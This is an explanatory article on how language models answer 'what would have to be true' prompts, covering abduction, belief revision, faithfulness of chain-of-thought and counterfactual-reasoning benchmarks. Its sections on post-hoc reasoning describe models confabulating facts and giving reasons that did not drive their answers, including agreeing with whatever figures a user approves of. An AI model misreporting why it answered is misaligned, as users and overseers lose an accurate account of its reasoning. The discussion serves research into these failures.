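# Asking language models what would have to be true: structured reasoning and confabulated justification

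## What the question asks for and what kinds of answer it gets

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and a prompt is the text a user gives it. In a necessity-style prompt, the user grants a premise and asks what would have to be true for it to fit with other knowledge, rather than whether the premise is true. A planner might ask this about a forecast, or a historian about a claim that seems inconsistent with the rest of the record. The model treats the premise as true for the sake of reasoning, without asserting it (philosophers call this supposition), and works out an answer from its background knowledge, which is what it learned in training rather than from the prompt.

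The answers look much alike but differ considerably in reliability. A model can write a sentence that follows from the premise by arithmetic and then a guess about what might have happened, both in the same confident tone.

### A shop with fewer visitors and higher sales

Suppose a shop's sales rose by 10% although its visitors fell by 20%. Sales equal the number of visitors times the average spending per visitor, so spending per visitor must be 1.10/0.80 = 1.375 times its old level, a rise of 37.5%. For example, if 1,000 visitors a week used to spend £20 each, sales were £20,000, and now 800 visitors spend £22,000, or £27.50 each. The rise in spending per visitor is a necessary condition, meaning that the premise could not be true without it, given the knowledge held fixed (here, the formula for sales).

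"The shop launched a premium line" is a different sort of statement. It could explain why spending went up, but so could a price rise, or the loss of 200 people who only ever came in to browse. Losing those browsers would by itself lift the average from £20 to £25, leaving only the extra £2,000 of sales to explain. The premium line would leave the fall in visitors unexplained, and it would have to sell well enough to produce the figures. At best it is a sufficient explanation, meaning one that would make the premise true or likely, though others might too. Nothing in the prompt mentions a premium line. A model can offer one as a possibility, as the user asked, but if it writes "sales rose because the shop launched a premium line", it is confabulating, because it presents an invented fact as a known one.

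A subtler mistake, which involves no invented fact, is to present one possible explanation as a requirement. Spending per visitor is the share of visitors who buy something times the average purchase. If that share rises from 40% to 55% and the average purchase stays at £50, spending per visitor rises from £20 to £27.50. So a rise in spending per visitor doesn't imply that "customers must be making bigger purchases".

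### The general form

The reasoner has background knowledge K and is given a premise P. In the interesting cases, K and P cannot both be true, or P is at least very unlikely given K. The reasoner keeps a part of K, written K', that is compatible with P, and looks for an added statement E such that K' and E are consistent with each other and together support P. This is abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. An E that makes two apparently contradictory statements compatible is a reconciling explanation. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) sets language models the task of writing such explanations. In the shop example, K includes the assumption that spending per visitor stays about the same from year to year. K' leaves out that assumption and keeps the multiplication.

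Accounts of abduction differ in how strongly an explanation must support an observation. Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*, use the strict standard of formal logic, on which the knowledge base and the explanation together entail the observation. Few everyday explanations meet this standard. Boutilier and Becher (1993), in *Abduction As Belief Revision*, require only that someone who came to believe the explanation would also come to believe the observation. On their account, rain explains wet grass because lawns are not normally covered, even though rain would leave the grass on a covered lawn dry. They also rank explanations by plausibility, since a tanker truck exploding in front of the house would explain wet grass too. In a longer treatment, Boutilier and Becher (1995), in *Abduction as belief revision*, allow an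 even weaker relation, in which the explanation only makes the observation consistent with other beliefs. An answer to a necessity-style prompt that asks how a premise could "fit" may need to meet only this weaker standard.

With the strict standard, the two kinds of answer have these forms, where ⊨ means "entails":

- Explanation: K' ∪ {E} is consistent, and K' ∪ {E} ⊨ P.
- Necessary condition: K' ∪ {P} ⊨ N.

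The explanation leads to the premise, and the premise leads to the necessary condition. It follows that N is common to every reconciliation that keeps K'. If K' and E entail P, and K' and P entail N, then K' and E entail N, whatever E may be. Premium line or price rise, the 37.5% is there. (Where E only makes P likely, N follows once P itself is added: a premium line can flop.)

The converse also holds, because the definition lets P count as an explanation of itself. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a knowledge base from which one cannot derive that Bob got a job. Adding the hypothesis that Bob is an expert in AI would yield that conclusion. So would adding the hypothesis that Bob got the job, which the paper labels trivial but which counts under the formal definition. Anything that all the reconciliations share must therefore follow from K' and P, and so must be a necessary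 condition. Because the trivial explanation is useless as an answer to a user, *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation* (2026) requires at minimum that the background theory not entail the observation without the hypothesis, and that the hypothesis not entail it without the background theory.

Schmidt and colleagues define "necessary" a little differently. They call a hypothesis necessary if it appears in every smallest explanation. Their example is a sailor who finds nobody out for the usual Wednesday race. By the rules in his knowledge base, either a calm or a storm on a Wednesday means no race. The two smallest explanations are therefore "Wednesday and calm" and "Wednesday and storm", and only Wednesday appears in both, so it counts as necessary. But the empty water does not entail that it is Wednesday. If the rules also had a strike by the race officials cancel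 racing on any day, and the strike counted as a hypothesis, Wednesday would no longer be necessary. When a model lists four possible causes and concludes that what they have in common "must" be true, it is making the same kind of claim. Unlike the 37.5%, that claim holds only if the list is complete.

### Which beliefs stay fixed

Everything above takes K' as settled, but logic does not settle it. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argued against treating reasoning as a kind of proof. For him, reasoning is a procedure for changing one's view, and it removes beliefs as well as adding them. Suppose a person believes p, and believes that if p then q, and then sees that q is absurd. The two beliefs imply q, but it does not follow that the person should now believe q, since they may do better to give up p or "if p then q". Logic shows that these beliefs conflict, but on Harman's account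 the choice of which to give up depends chiefly on conservatism (changing no more than one has reason to) and coherence, which includes leaving less unexplained. He also thought that someone with no easy way to resolve a contradiction may sensibly live with it for a time and keep it isolated. Philosophers still argue over what authority this leaves to logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* has a section on "Harman's challenge".

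Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, gives the example of a database that holds four statements: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. At least one of the four statements has to be given up, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

As a necessity-style prompt, the case becomes "Suppose the bird in the trap is black. What would have to be true?" If any of the four statements can be given up, the only necessary condition is that at least one of them is false. If we hold fixed that the bird is a swan from Sweden and that Sweden is in Europe, then it must be true that some European swans are not white. If we instead hold fixed the rule about swans and the geography, then either the bird is not a swan or it is not from Sweden. Each answer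 is correct for its own K'. Gärdenfors mentions two ideas that might guide the choice of what to hold fixed: losing as little information as possible, and giving up the least entrenched beliefs. *Abduction and World Model Revision* recommends much the same when a theory conflicts with an observation: suppressing the parts that the contradiction makes doubtful and building the explanation on the more solid principles.

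The shop example has the same ambiguity. If "spending per visitor" just means total sales divided by visitors, the 37.5% follows from arithmetic alone. But suppose the owner knows from the till that visitors still spend £20 each, and wants to hold that fixed. Then 800 visitors account for £16,000, and the other £6,000 must have come from sales without a visit, such as online orders. The answer "visitors must be spending more at the till" depends on the assumption that there are no such sales, and should state it as part of what would have to be true.

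Necessary conditions are also easy to produce. The premise implies that the shop had some visitors, that its sales were not zero, and so on without end. Harman warned against cluttering a finite mind with the trivial consequences of its beliefs, and the same warning applies to answers. The conditions worth stating are those that someone could check and that would have seemed doubtful beforehand.

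### The same problem in four prompts

The shop's figures can go into a prompt in several ways, and the wording decides what the model may leave open.

| Prompt | Wording | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Did this shop's sales rise 10% while its visitors fell 20%?" | A verdict on the premise |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | The same question, followed by "Reason step by step, then answer." | Written reasoning, then a verdict |
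| "What if" prompt | "Suppose visitors fell 20% and sales rose 10%. What would happen?" | Consequences of the premise |
| Necessity-style prompt | "Suppose visitors fell 20% and sales rose 10%. What would have to be true for this to fit with what you know?" | Conditions on the premise, and usually explanations of it |

A direct question asks for the answer without asking for reasons or conditions. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, and since the verdict is still to come, the reasoning has at least a chance of changing it. In the other two prompts the user has fixed the premise, so no amount of reasoning is supposed to overturn it. (A model may still write a chain of thought before it replies to either. That text is then about the conditions or the consequences.)

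The "what if" prompt comes closest to the necessity-style one. It has the same direction as the conditional on which Boutilier and Becher build their theory: if an agent were to believe A, it would also believe B. Strictly speaking, the 37.5% answers both prompts, because a necessary condition is a consequence of the premise. In ordinary use, though, the two prompts get different answers. Answers to "What would happen?" tend to describe later effects, such as shorter queues or a landlord who asks for more rent. Answers to "What would have to be true?" tend to describe what had to be in place already, mixing strict consequences with abductive guesses. The question's grammar doesn't separate the two, so the model has to mark which is which.

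### Reasons that come after the conclusion

A post-hoc rationalisation consists of reasons composed after the conclusion is fixed. Those reasons may still be good, though the term sounds like an accusation. An auditor who receives a correct total and then works out which entries produce it is reasoning post hoc. The worry is about the further claim, which often accompanies such reasons, that they led to the conclusion.

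Psychologists studied that worry long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that when asked why they did something, they name whatever cause seems plausible. In their best-known study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody spontaneously gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer raised it.

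In another of their studies, which is closer to the problem here, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, such word pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers (in this case "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. These reasons may well be true, but they leave out the influence that the experiment detected.

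Nisbett and Wilson qualified their claim. They conceded that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that people who named some other influence may often have been right that it mattered more. They also held that reports of one's own reasons can be correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Adair and Spinner (1981) went further in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, calling the review of earlier research selective and arguing that the data could reflect cues that experiments give their subjects about how to respond. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objected that the stocking study concerns what caused a decision, whereas introspection concerns the deciding itself, so the result cannot show that introspection is untrustworthy. Even if the critics are right about introspection, a reason can be plausible, and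 even true, without being what moved the person. This point also applies to models, though the four-to-one ratio describes only the shoppers.

For language models the corresponding term is faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. A sequence of valid steps can fail this standard because it may have nothing to do with what drove the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning. Reasoning is unfaithful when the prompt influences the answer directly, in which case the text may look plausible without representing the computation.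 *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer pre-committed when the model settles on it before writing any reasoning.

"Confabulation" comes from the clinic. As *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recounts, patients with certain brain lesions give fluent, coherent and false explanations of their own behaviour, and they are not lying, because they believe what they say. Whether a language model believes anything is a question that its text can leave open. A justification from a model can be confabulated in two ways, and it helps to keep them apart:

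- The model presents an invented fact as known. It writes that the shop launched a premium line, and no source for this exists. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reserves the word "confabulation" for a failure of this sort, in which the model states false premises to support an answer. It uses "non-entailment" for true premises from which the conclusion does not follow.
- The model presents a reason that played no part as the reason for its answer. Suppose a user remarks that the sales figures look right to her and asks whether they are credible. The model says yes and cites the arithmetic. The arithmetic is correct, but if the model would have said yes to any figures she approved of, it is not why the model said yes.

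An invented fact and a false account of the process can each occur without the other. A model might invent the premium line and then really rely on it, which makes its reasoning faithful but false. Invented facts can be caught by checking them against the world, but catching a false account of the process requires finding out what changes the answer. A model's own account of its mistakes is no substitute for that test. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) collected such accounts from six models that had misjudged an author's age, and concluded that they are better read as plausible text than as a readout of the process.

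A necessity-style prompt asks for post-hoc reasons. The user supplies the conclusion and the model writes with it in view, which is known as answer-conditioned generation. Boutilier and Becher distinguish a hypothetical explanation, a new belief that an agent could adopt and that would be enough to lead it to accept the observation, from a factual one, which cites something the agent already believes. The prompt asks for the hypothetical kind, and there is nothing wrong with that as long as the reasons are still treated as hypothetical.

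Problems arise when someone offers the reasons as evidence for the premise. An explanation E shows that P is possible, but it guarantees only that P has a probability of at least Pr(E) × Pr(P given E). In an invented example, one shop in twenty launches a premium line in a given year and one in ten of those then sees numbers like these, so the premium line guarantees the premise a probability of only 0.5%. Making the story more vivid doesn't raise that figure. A necessary condition N sets an upper limit instead. Since P and K' together entail N, the premise can be no more probable than N if K' is certain. If only 2% of shops ever see spending per visitor rise by 37.5% or more in a year, the premise has a probability of at most 2%, and an owner whose records show no such rise can reject it outright. The answers that "must" be true are therefore mostly useful as tests that the premise could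 fail.

The reasons also mislead when readers take them as a record of how the model decided. The model did not decide whether to accept the premise, because the user stipulated it. If the model is later asked why it accepted the shop's figures and replies "because of the premium line", its answer contains both kinds of confabulation. The accurate reply is that the prompt told it to suppose the figures were true.

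## Reasoning from a premise the model takes to be false

The shop's figures were surprising but possible. Users also write necessity-style prompts about premises that the model has learned are false. A historian might ask, for example, what would have to be true for a lost battle to have been won. The model then has to suppose something that contradicts its background knowledge. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of task, which require the model to use its knowledge in opposite ways.

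In a task of pure logic, a model should ignore what it knows about the world. The argument "all pigs are birds, and all birds can fly, so all pigs can fly" is valid because its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever is true of real pigs. In a counterfactual task, the model needs most of what it knows. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to give up the belief that Paris is in France but keep the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

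Necessity-style prompts resemble the Eiffel Tower question because they ask how a premise fits with other knowledge. Pure logic tasks are still relevant, because a model that stops assuming a false premise within a two-line argument is unlikely to keep assuming it while also working out which of its other beliefs would still be true.

Wu and colleagues made an early case for such tests in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) cites them as finding that models perform worse when a task contradicts their training data, and as suspecting that models solve many standard tasks by matching patterns. The 2023 work is dated because it concerns much earlier models, but the suspicion shaped later studies.

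### CounterLogic

Joishy and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model the premises that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. It follows that some cars are not vehicles, but when asked whether there were any such cars, the model repeatedly answered no. When they swapped "cars" and "vehicles", so that the conclusion became "some vehicles are not cars", it answered yes. Both arguments have the same valid form (if p then q; not q; therefore not p), but only the swapped version has a true conclusion.

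The CounterLogic benchmark contains 1,800 reasoning items, 200 for each of nine logical schemas. The schemas are filled with true and false sentences, such as "All cats are felines" and "Some cats are not felines", written from ten nested triples such as Siameses, cats and felines. Half the items are valid and half are not, and within each schema half are believable and half are unbelievable. This design separates whether a conclusion follows from whether it is true. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote the items as ordinary passages and questions so that the models under test could not just recognise a textbook form.

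Joishy and colleagues tested 11 models on CounterLogic and five existing datasets. Eight of the models date from 2024 and three from early 2025, so the results describe an older generation. The models wrote a chain of thought and were told to judge only whether the conclusion followed, regardless of whether the premises were true. On average they got 72% right when the conclusion agreed with background knowledge and 58% when it conflicted.

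Negation lowered accuracy on CounterLogic, from an average of about 84% on schemas without it to about 74% on schemas with it. The reported gap in accuracy between believable and unbelievable items was over 30 points on two schemas that involve negation: the disjunctive syllogism (p or q; not p; therefore q) and the destructive dilemma, which reasons backwards from two conditionals at once. The gap was minimal on plain "if p then q; p; therefore q".

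The 14-point average is less reliable than it looks. It covers only valid items, for which the right answer is always that the conclusion follows, so a model that said yes to whatever it believed would produce a gap without doing any logic. Four of the six datasets had no independent labels for believability, so the labels came from the models' own judgements. In those four, the believable and unbelievable groups contain different questions, which may differ in difficulty for other reasons. In one dataset, unbelievable items outnumber believable ones by about 15 to 1.

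The gap also varies widely between datasets. On a set of syllogisms with ready-made labels, it averaged 27 points. On CounterLogic, the published figures for the 11 models average to a gap of only about 4 points, and two models did slightly better on the unbelievable items. This is hard to reconcile with gaps of over 30 points on two of nine equally large schemas. If both figures are right, the other seven schemas must on average show a small gap in the opposite direction, yet the paper describes the gap as universal. The syllogisms are therefore the better evidence. Even on the syllogisms, the two models trained to reason at length before answering had almost no gap. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% against 98%, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 90% on both kinds of item.

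### Flag and Reason

Joishy and colleagues also tested a remedy, Flag and Reason, which takes two turns of conversation:

1. The user shows the model the conclusion alone and asks whether it is factually correct, yes or no.
2. In the same conversation, the user presents the full argument and asks whether the conclusion follows, whatever the truth of the premises.

This cut the average gap across the six datasets from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. On syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76% to nearly 100%. Putting both steps in a single prompt eliminated the gain.

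It didn't help everywhere. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Meta model in the study, fell from 92% to 76% on those same unbelievable syllogisms, and Gemini 1.5 Flash lost almost 4 points on CounterLogic overall. Average CounterLogic accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points on valid items but by only about 1 point over all items. Since half the items are invalid, the models must have become roughly 3 or 4 points worse at rejecting invalid arguments, assuming that the published tables describe the same runs. Part of the improvement on that benchmark therefore looks like a greater tendency to answer yes.

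The obvious way to adapt this to a necessity-style prompt is to ask first whether the premise is true, then ask in a new turn what would have to be true for it to hold. The study did not test this. The second step in Flag and Reason is a yes-or-no judgement of validity, so extending the result to open-ended conditions is an inference.

### Is it a failure to suppress beliefs?

Joishy and colleagues attribute the gap to a failure of "belief inhibition". In their account, the models can do the logic but cannot suppress what they know when it contradicts the premises. The term comes from research on people, who also tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they believe.

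Several of their results do show background knowledge affecting judgements that should not depend on it. When they replaced the nouns in the syllogisms with random strings, so that "cat" became something like "nsjf", accuracy fell between the believable and the unbelievable versions. The logical form was the same in all three, so weak logic alone cannot explain the order. It also suggests that part of the gap comes from help on the believable items, where a model can be right without reasoning at all. Longer chains of inference barely changed the gap, which counts against the idea that models merely lose their place. (This test is weaker than it sounds, since the added steps were all true statements and so brought in length without new conflict.)

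None of this shows that a model retrieves a belief and then fails to hold it back. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, propose something different, which is that models represent "valid" and "true" in much the same way. They gave 1,280 syllogisms to ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B made errors in both directions, which the valid-only comparison in the CounterLogic study could not reveal:

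| Syllogism | Correct without chain of thought | Correct with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98% | 100% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues then recorded the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) just before each answer. They subtracted the average for arguments the model classified as invalid from the average for those it classified as valid, which gave them a "validity" direction. They obtained a "plausibility" direction in the same way, from statements the model classified as true or false. In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine similarity between the directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. For directions from two unrelated yes-or-no tasks, the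 similarity was near 0.1 or slightly negative, so the overlap isn't explained just by both tasks having two possible answers. Adding the plausibility direction to the activations during the validity task could change the model's answer. Across models and prompts, greater similarity between the directions was also associated with a stronger influence of believability on the answers.

On this view, the model may have no separate belief to suppress, because it partly confuses whether a statement is true with whether it follows. Flag and Reason fits this reading equally well. Asking about truth first, in a separate turn, might help the model treat the next question as a different one, or it might help because the model has already stated its belief and the next turn asks for something new. The failure of the single-prompt version is compatible with all these explanations. Starting with an unrelated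 yes-or-no question would be a useful control, since any gain from it could not come from flagging a conflict.

Overlap doesn't fully explain this either. A chain of thought sharply reduced the influence of believability, but the two directions stayed about as similar as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave the reason open. They conjecture that the confusion comes from training data, where most valid arguments also have true premises.

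Joishy and colleagues support their account with an analysis of the models' written reasoning. They removed individual sentences, regenerated the rest, and checked which later sentences still appeared. Without Flag and Reason, sentences that recalled facts or expressed uncertainty strongly influenced what followed. With it, sentences that carried out deductions mattered more. But this measures how text affects later text. They also compared how much text each kind of sentence took up, using cases where Flag and Reason had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The analysis describes what successful reasoning looked like, and "suppression" remains a metaphor for it.

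### Combining a false premise with what survives it

Yamin and colleagues tested the ability that necessity-style prompts need. They asked models to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question whose answer required a further causal link from background knowledge. They tested GPT-4o with a direct question, with a chain-of-thought prompt, and after fine-tuning on 160 counterfactual examples with worked reasoning. They also tested GPT-5 Thinking, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Guessing would score 50%.

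| Relation to background knowledge | Assumption | Question | Models without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces it | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
| Adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | Slightly better |
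| Is irrelevant to the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, with GPT-5 near 100% | Higher than GPT-4o without it |

When the assumption contradicted their prior knowledge, the models did little better than random guessing, even with chain-of-thought reasoning. On the syllogisms, by contrast, writing out the reasoning removed most of the problem. This is probably because a syllogism contains all the information needed, so a model that reasons step by step can rely on the premises alone. The cactus question requires outside knowledge, and each step is another chance to bring in the wrong fact.

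The questions are ambiguous. The intended answer to the cactus question is presumably yes, since cacti grow in deserts. But a model that keeps the belief that too much rain rots cactus roots could answer no. As with the black swan in the trap, the answer depends on which beliefs stay fixed, and the prompt does not specify them. The model has to judge whether one event "logically" causes another, and the prompt encourages extrapolation beyond the context. Some of the near-chance score may therefore reflect a disagreement about K' rather than an inability to suppose. A user who writes a necessity-style prompt can reduce this ambiguity by stating what to hold fixed.

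To rule out the effects of commercial training, which rewards factual answers, Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts. These models learned to chain two facts together. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions with a counterfactual premise, which was sometimes irrelevant, like a premise about New York in a question about the Eiffel Tower. The models soon learned to repeat whatever the premise named. For the Eiffel Tower question, this shortcut correctly gives "Italy" if the premise moves Paris to Italy, but wrongly gives "Canada" if the premise moves New York to Canada. The models never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises. When the researchers instead mixed counterfactual examples into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question.

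So models can err either by falling back on stored facts or by letting the premise change answers it should not affect. The commercial models mostly made the first error and the small ones mostly made the second. Yamin and colleagues suspect that training for factuality explains the difference, but they did not test this. In response to a necessity-style prompt, a model making the first error would give conditions that assume, without saying so, that the premise is false. A model making the second would revise beliefs that the premise does not affect.

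### When the prompt supplies an explanation

A prompt can also give reasons for the premise. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, studied what happens when a passage in the prompt contradicts what a model has learned. One of their questions was about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. If a model believed the answer was fishing, they gave it a passage about residents who work in IT, medicine and trading. Another version of the passage added something very like a reconciling explanation, attributing a shift away from fishing to better education and nearby cities.

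The explanation made models follow the passage more. This helped when the task was to answer from the passage, and did harm when the task was to ignore it:

| Model | From the passage, without explanation | From the passage, with explanation | From own knowledge, without explanation | From own knowledge, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 42% | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 57% | 49% | 28% |

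Repeating the passage until it was about as long as the explained version also improved answers from the passage, and it distracted models less than the explained version did when they were supposed to use their own knowledge. Contradictory passages also lowered the accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5.2. Asked to rely on its own knowledge, it got 89% right with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 34% with a plausible passage that contradicted it, and 72% with an absurd one.

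These experiments varied explanations supplied in the passage. They did not compare models asked for a rationale with models not asked for one, so they cannot show that asking for a rationale increases reliance on the prompt. However, a model answering a necessity-style prompt writes its own explanations in favour of the premise, then continues from text that includes them. If these explanations have the same effect as the supplied ones, later answers in the same conversation may also favour the premise, but that remains to be tested.

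Sun and colleagues also gave models a task that explicitly required combining their own knowledge with the passage. The correct response was to select both the answer the model had learned and the one in the passage. With plausible contradictory passages, three of the smaller open models never selected exactly the right pair, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in about 0.5% of cases. They tended to give one answer or the other. Selecting two rival answers is easier than explaining how both could hold, so the result is discouraging for models of that size.

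### Open-ended "what if" questions

Most of these tests have short answers, whereas a necessity-style prompt requires an explanation. The closest large test of longer answers is WhatIfBench, introduced in *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026). Its 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, cover science, history, society and mixtures of these. The questions have no single right answer, so the authors score the explanation.

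The method turns each answer into a causal graph. A judge model, GPT-5.4, splits the answer into separate claims and draws an arrow wherever the text presents one claim as the cause, condition or result of another. It then checks each causal arrow against the answer, passing it only if the answer states the link clearly and in the right direction. The process score is the share of causal arrows that pass. This score doesn't depend on whether the links are true, so a coherent answer built on false links could score well. A second score uses criteria written for each question, including whether the answer stays with the premise, covers the main mechanisms and admits uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two.

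GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, at 64.6 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 59.1, and the lowest score was 52.0. The same six models scored between 90% and 93% on IfQA, an older test of short questions with a counterfactual premise. So accepting a false premise long enough to give a brief answer is no longer the main difficulty for models of this generation.

Wang and colleagues sorted the answers that scored below 60 by type of failure, and an answer could have more than one type. The most common was the causal gap, in which an answer mentions a plausible consequence but omits the steps leading to it. It appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Premise drift, in which an answer departs from the supposed situation, appeared in 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30% to 39% of the other models'. Other failures included stopping partway through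 a long chain of effects and naming an outcome without giving a mechanism.

The scores agreed fairly well with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human raters. A second judge from another company ranked the six models in the same order, but both judges could share a bias. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when grading answers, sometimes marked down a response that matched the answer key because it contradicted what GPT-4o had learned. A judge that did this would wrongly mark down some answers that stay faithful to a false premise.

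The benchmark's "what if" questions overlap with necessity-style prompts, because a convincing alternative history has to specify where events diverged. In the authors' worked example, an answer with plausible causal links lost marks partly because it didn't develop the point of divergence enough. Asking for that point directly may therefore elicit detail that models tend to leave out. The benefit could be modest, though, since two prompting methods designed for counterfactual questions raised GPT-5.5's score by only 2.6 and 1.4 points.

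## Generating an explanation that reconciles conflicting statements

An open-ended "what if" question lets a model decide how the imagined world differs from the real one. A narrower task, which Chan and colleagues call reconciliatory explanation generation, gives the model two statements that seem to conflict and has it write a third that lets both stand. Of the tasks researchers have measured, this is the closest to asking what would have to be true, because the model has to accept both statements and state what else might be the case.

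### Two tests for an explanation

The task builds on natural language inference, a standard exercise in judging how one sentence bears on another. Given a premise p, a hypothesis h is entailed if it is most likely true, contradictory if it is most likely false, and otherwise neutral. Chan and colleagues start from a contradictory pair and ask a model for an explanation e. A second model, the judge, then applies two tests:

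- e is effective if p and e together entail h.
- e is coherent if e does not contradict p.

An explanation succeeds if it passes both tests. In their example, p is "Cassie hates coffee" and h is "She buys coffee every day". The first explanation below is theirs, and the other two are invented so that each fails one.

| Explanation e | Effective? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| Cassie has the daily chore of buying coffee for all her co-workers. | Yes | Yes |
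| Cassie works next door to a café. | No: she could walk past it | Yes |
| Cassie loves coffee and buys a cup every morning. | Yes | No: it contradicts p |

These tests are a relaxed version of the general form of an explanation. Here p corresponds to K', the background knowledge held fixed, and h corresponds to P, the surprising statement that a user would supply as the premise (so "premise" now refers to h rather than p). "Entails" is also looser than in logic, which fits the philosopher Carl Hempel's view that an explanation should make what it explains highly likely.

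The coherence test also rules out the trivial explanation, in which a statement explains itself. Since h contradicts p, an explanation that only repeats h also contradicts p. Qwen3.5-2B, a small Alibaba model, made this mistake with a pair about the price of newspaper preprints. The price was very low in p and up to $5 in h. The model replied that preprints can cost as much as $5 because marginal costs are very low. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the low price was for single copies and that a bundle of about 100 might cost $5.

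The experiment differs from a necessity-style prompt in two ways. The model is given both conflicting statements, whereas a user usually states one and leaves the model to find the other in its background knowledge. The model is also asked for a plausible explanation, which is at best a sufficient one, and never for a necessary condition. The results therefore apply to necessity-style prompts only by inference, and only to the explanatory part of the answer.

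### The pairs and the scores

The pairs come from a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair. "Contradiction" was the most common label for 275 pairs, but never unanimous, and on average 62% of the annotators chose it. In one pair, one statement is that the National Football League semifinals are set, and the other is that "they" were unable to disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy annotators labelled this pair a contradiction. To reconcile the statements, Chan and colleagues suggest that the organisers had chosen the dates but had promised to keep them confidential for a while.

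*Semantic Commit* (2025) distinguishes a direct conflict, between statements that cannot both be true on a normal interpretation, from an ambiguous conflict, which extra context can resolve. Some of the pairs are close to the boundary. In one, a speaker says that a man donates a lot of the material but "not everything", while in h he donates all of it. The proposed reconciliation is that "all" means everything he had, even though the recipients needed more. This reinterprets the wording without adding an event. An answer to a necessity-style prompt may also do this, but it should make the reinterpretation explicit, because claims about meaning and claims about events need different checks.

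The judge was Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model. It considered 195 of the 275 pairs contradictory, and the study used only those. Thirteen models each wrote one explanation per pair in two modes. In non-thinking mode they answered at once, and in thinking mode they wrote a chain of thought first. These are eight of them:

| Model | Success, non-thinking | Success, thinking | Coherence, thinking | Effectiveness, thinking |
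|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 11% | 16% | 73% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13% | 41% | 74% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44% | 54% | 81% | 71% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 31% | 85% | 38% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46% | 47% | 81% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35% | 62% | 89% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44% | 61% | 81% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 63% | 80% | 79% |

The best score was 62.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 70%. It is unclear how much room for improvement remains, because there is no score for explanations written by people and some pairs of statements may have no good reconciliation.

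Coherence was easier to achieve than effectiveness for most models. Across both modes, coherence ranged from 66% to 91% and effectiveness from 18% to 79%. A vague sentence can easily avoid contradicting p, but it won't make h likely. In one pair, for example, p is that a single large clay pot cooked all of a group's food, and h is that the group used multiple clay pots. In non-thinking mode, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that the pot was probably a communal vessel and that the group did not cook in individual pots. This explanation is consistent with p but doesn't make h more likely.

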